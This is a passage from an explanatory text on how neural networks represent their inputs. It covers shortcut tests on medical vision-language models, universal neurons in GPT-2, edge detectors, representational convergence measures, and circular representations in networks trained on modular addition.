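LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so it reacted to the image, but its answers did not depend on the finding. The other four models used the image but kept about half of their originally correct answers after those answers had become wrong.

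These differences had not shown up in accuracy. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, a model given only the text scored 91.8%, higher than any vision-language model that used the image. Two of the study's three radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The same study shows why removing the image can give misleading results. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise, the three vision-language models that normally used the image output "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. They therefore kept all their correct "no" answers without inferring them from the text.

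A model that passes the swap test may still rely on a shortcut in the image. Another patient's X-ray differs in the scanner used, the patient's position and much else, some of which may be correlated with the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues checked one of these differences, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The four systems' outputs still followed the finding when all the images had the same view, though somewhat less strongly.

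For a more precise test, they blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers, more than when an equal area elsewhere was blacked out. The image-only classifier changed only 6.3% of its answers, although it was the most accurate system on these kinds of questions. It may have been using a shortcut outside the marked region, or the disease may have left other signs there. For some findings, the blacked-out box may itself have revealed the answer, since a box drawn around an enlarged heart still shows how large the heart is.

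## Evidence from comparing separately trained networks

If networks that start from different random weights learn the same representation, it is probably not an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) expect features that many models share to be "more fundamental". Whether they are depends on why the models share them. The task may require them, or the models may have learned from the same data in the same way.

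### Edge detectors

The best-known case of agreement is between animals and machines. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges and bars at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. AlexNet, trained in 2012 to name the objects in photographs, developed similar detectors in its first layer, along with detectors for patches of colour.

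Bruno Olshausen and David Field got the same result in 1996 without labels or objects. Their method, sparse coding, describes small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. If *φ*ᵢ is a pattern and *a*ᵢ is the amount of it in a patch, training minimises

Σ (patch − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ|,

where the outer sum in the first term runs over the pixels. The second term favours descriptions that use few patterns at once. Most of the learned patterns were short edges and stripes at various angles.

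Edges suit this purpose because photographs show objects, and brightness tends to change abruptly at an object's outline. For example, suppose the left four pixels in a row of eight have the value −1 and the right four have the value +1. Describing the row takes eight nonzero numbers pixel by pixel, four as a sum of waves, and only one with a pattern that has an edge in the middle.

Correlations between pairs of pixels would not be enough to produce edge detectors. Smoothed random noise also has neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, but once those correlations are removed, every direction in the data looks the same and no set of patterns represents the data more sparsely than another. Natural images still contain outlines after the same correlations are removed, because an outline lines up many pixels at once.

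Sparse coding, AlexNet and the cat's brain have different objectives, yet all three use edge detectors, which is good evidence that the structure of images favours them. However, Hubel and Wiesel found such neurons in kittens with no visual experience, so evolution may partly explain the cat's edge detectors.

Edge detectors also come close to meeting the definition of a learning primitive. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained a network on one. Its first two layers worked almost as well for the other half as layers trained on those classes. Edge detectors also stay useful when the background changes, because a cow on a beach still has an outline. But a network can use them to detect blades of grass and then rely on the grass to recognize cows, so a shortcut can be built from primitives.

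### Matching units in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for single units that matched across five versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They chose these conditions to make matches as likely as possible. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each of the other four whose activity was most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens.

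With so many candidates, some will match well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing the other model's units with random mixtures of units from the same layer, and calculated

excess correlation = average best match among units − average best match among mixtures.

A unit counted as universal if the excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

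The universal units usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, another responded in medical texts, and another made the model less likely to predict a year. They were mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of units that each detect one specific thing.

The models could have learned the same features despite the low percentages. If one model carries a feature in a single unit and another spreads it over ten, there may be no pair of units that matches well. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. Still, the share of matching units is far below the moderate or high share that Yamins and Nayebi expected, though the assumptions of their theorem may not hold for these models.

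A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal units appeared early in training and that over 80% of them stayed universal later in training. Ablating them raised the models' loss significantly, which shows that the models use these units but not that being shared makes a unit important. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal units tend to have large weights, so a fair comparison would also ablate non-universal units with equally large weights.

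Separately trained models can also have a similar overall structure but differ in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared maps of the internal structure of four small models trained from different starting weights. The maps had very similar overall shapes, but in two of the models one part, the "spacing fin", went through a stage that did not occur in the other two.

### Agreement about which inputs are similar

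Two networks can organise inputs in the same way even if none of their units match. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when the models are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It resembles the claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis that many kinds of learner come to use the same summaries.

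Their main measure compares neighbours. Give an image model a set of photographs and a language model the matching captions. For each item, list the *k* items whose activity is closest to it in each model. Then

mutual nearest-neighbour overlap = average number of items on both lists / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a cow share three items, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement rose with the models' size and capability.

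Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One is width. Many studies use a measure of overall similarity called centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. For two layers of unrelated random noise, with *d* units each and *n* inputs, its value is roughly

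(*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.09 if each has 100 units and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Layer width affects the neighbour measure much less. Its expected value for unrelated layers is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

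Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a photograph of a cow might be paired with a caption about a boat. They repeated the comparison many times with shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. This removed most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

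Two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours but disagree on distances. One model might place a horse at distance 1 from a cow and a tractor at distance 3 from it, while another places them at 1 and 100. In both, the horse is the cow's nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised theory behind the Platonic hypothesis implies that the distances should agree too, so the surviving evidence supports a weaker claim than the theory makes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading the result as "local structure converges and global structure does not", because the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

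Even strong agreement about which items are neighbours would not show that the models had captured the right structure. An image model that relies on backgrounds would place cows near sheep because both stand on grass. A language model might also place them near each other because captions for both mention fields and grazing.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out how a network solves it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face *p* is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Many experiments use *p* = 59.

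Trained networks often place the numbers on a circle. For a frequency *f*, the number *a* goes to the point

(cos(2π*fa*/*p*), sin(2π*fa*/*p*)).

If *f* is 1, the numbers follow one another around the circle in order. If it is 17, each number lies 17 places after the one before. These waves are called Fourier components. Adding numbers now amounts to adding angles, which wrap around at a full turn just as the sums wrap around at *p*. A network can score each possible answer *c* by

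cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

which has its highest value, 1, when *c* is correct.

With a single circle and *p* = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.994, so a small error can change which answer scores highest. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because an answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

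All 29 possible frequencies are present at random strengths before training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that only three to five usually survive. Frequencies that were stronger at the start, or that grew faster in the first steps, survived more often, and a simple classifier using both properties predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. A trained network could not do the task when only one of its circles was kept. Its loss was still high with two circles and close to zero with three.

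*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar competition occurs inside a single unit of a simplified network. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until the unit carries only that frequency. Each unit gives a noisy answer, but the errors cancel across many units with evenly spread phases.

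Two networks trained from different starting weights can therefore learn different frequencies. If each kept four of the 29 at random, they would have none in common 53% of the time. Frequency 17 might be indispensable to one network and absent from the other, so not every good solution needs it.

### Clock, pizza and a shared template

Researchers have also disagreed about whether networks that place numbers on a circle all add them the same way. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a transformer that added the angles directly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and attention layers can multiply.

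Zhong and colleagues found another method, which they named the pizza algorithm, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. It averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through 6:30 and 12:30. So do the midpoints of 5 and 8 and of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1. The line therefore identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock whatever their sum. The score reflects this weakness:

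|cos(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The first factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Many networks used neither method. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular representations by the researchers' strict criterion, and the share was about 6–12% for deeper ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That regularity may partly reflect the designs and settings researchers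 usually choose.

Two later studies argue that the methods are less different than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) likens the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each unit responds to a group of answers close together on its circle, and only the correct answer belongs to all the relevant groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. In many of them, replacing the units' activity with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy.

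Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the activity of whole groups of units with the same frequency. They included the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the activity in both formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape, which flattens into the disc.

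Zhong and colleagues' pizza and clock networks still differ, however, in how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two input numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean less dependence, the pizza network was rated 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Whether they count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

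| Level of description | Do networks that solve modular addition agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, by definition |
| General strategy | Yes, in every design that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Shape of the first layer's activity | A disc in three designs, a doughnut in a fourth |
| Frequencies | Often not, when only a few survive |
| Individual units | No, since a unit's frequency depends on its random starting weights |

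Agreement between networks is easier to find at a more abstract level, but it is also less informative. For example, "combine several groups that each contain the answer" describes many possible networks. A claim that separately trained networks learn the same thing is therefore informative only if it specifies the level at which they agree and what would have counted as disagreement.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

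*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of networks that behave identically but have very different internal representations. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a pixel and outputting its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Each unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

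One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. A program then altered the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding units. One line of descent produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with an equivalent layout to reproduce the skull. They started from random weights and used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. The two networks' images were practically indistinguishable.

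In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patchworks with no clear symmetry before the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms produce the two matching sides, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. They suggest that order matters, because the evolved network's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on the symmetry.

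Kumar and colleagues describe fractured pieces as redundant, but ablation might not reveal any redundancy. If one mechanism draws the left eye and another draws the right, disabling the first would spoil the left eye, and no other mechanism would compensate.

The comparison shows that perfect performance on every possible input does not determine what a network represents. It does not establish why these two networks' representations differ, because the search method, the way the network grew and the human choices along the way all differed too. People may have favoured regular images, for example. Evolution alone probably does not explain the difference, since networks evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image without human guidance also became bloated.

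The individual units might also have looked irregular only because they mixed the features of an orderly representation, as when two units carry *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at other directions in the activity and by changing many weights at once, and the trained network still looked disordered.

A more serious limitation is that drawing one skull is an easy task. Cao and Yamins argue that easy tasks have many solutions, which would make it unsurprising that two networks found different ones. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better by representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it would help where data are scarce. Their evidence from language models is weaker. In three attempts at each problem, GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but failed with chickens and ducks, and GPT-4 did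 not make that mistake.

Gradient descent can avoid such disorder. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the skull study, trained a second network to compress the first one's activity and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had much more regular units. With the same method, a transformer learning division modulo 97 needed only about a twelfth as many training steps before it solved new problems. This is some evidence that regular representations help networks generalise, though it again comes from a small artificial task.

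### Agreement on a shortcut

Most comparisons are between networks trained by gradient descent on similar data. These networks share a bias towards simple and easily available features, so they can all learn the same shortcut. For example, all four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested relied more on texture than on shape, and the separately trained networks in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues learned similar non-robust features.

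Suppose ten networks trained on photographs of cows all rely on grass. If each had an independent 50% chance of learning that shortcut, all ten would learn it only about 0.1% of the time, so their agreement would suggest that the task requires detecting grass. But if grass is so easy to detect that each network has a 95% chance of relying on it, all ten will do so about 60% of the time even though the task does not require it. Training another ten on the same photographs would add little evidence about whether the task requires detecting grass.

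Changing the starting weights is therefore a weak test. Changing the design or the objective removes some shared biases, so agreement between sparse coding and AlexNet on edges is more informative than agreement between two copies of AlexNet. Exposing a shortcut in the data also requires different training environments. Networks trained on cows in meadows and networks trained on cows in barns cannot all rely on grass, so a feature they share is more likely to be one the task requires. It could still be a shortcut common to both environments, like the chest tubes in different hospitals' X-rays of collapsed lungs.
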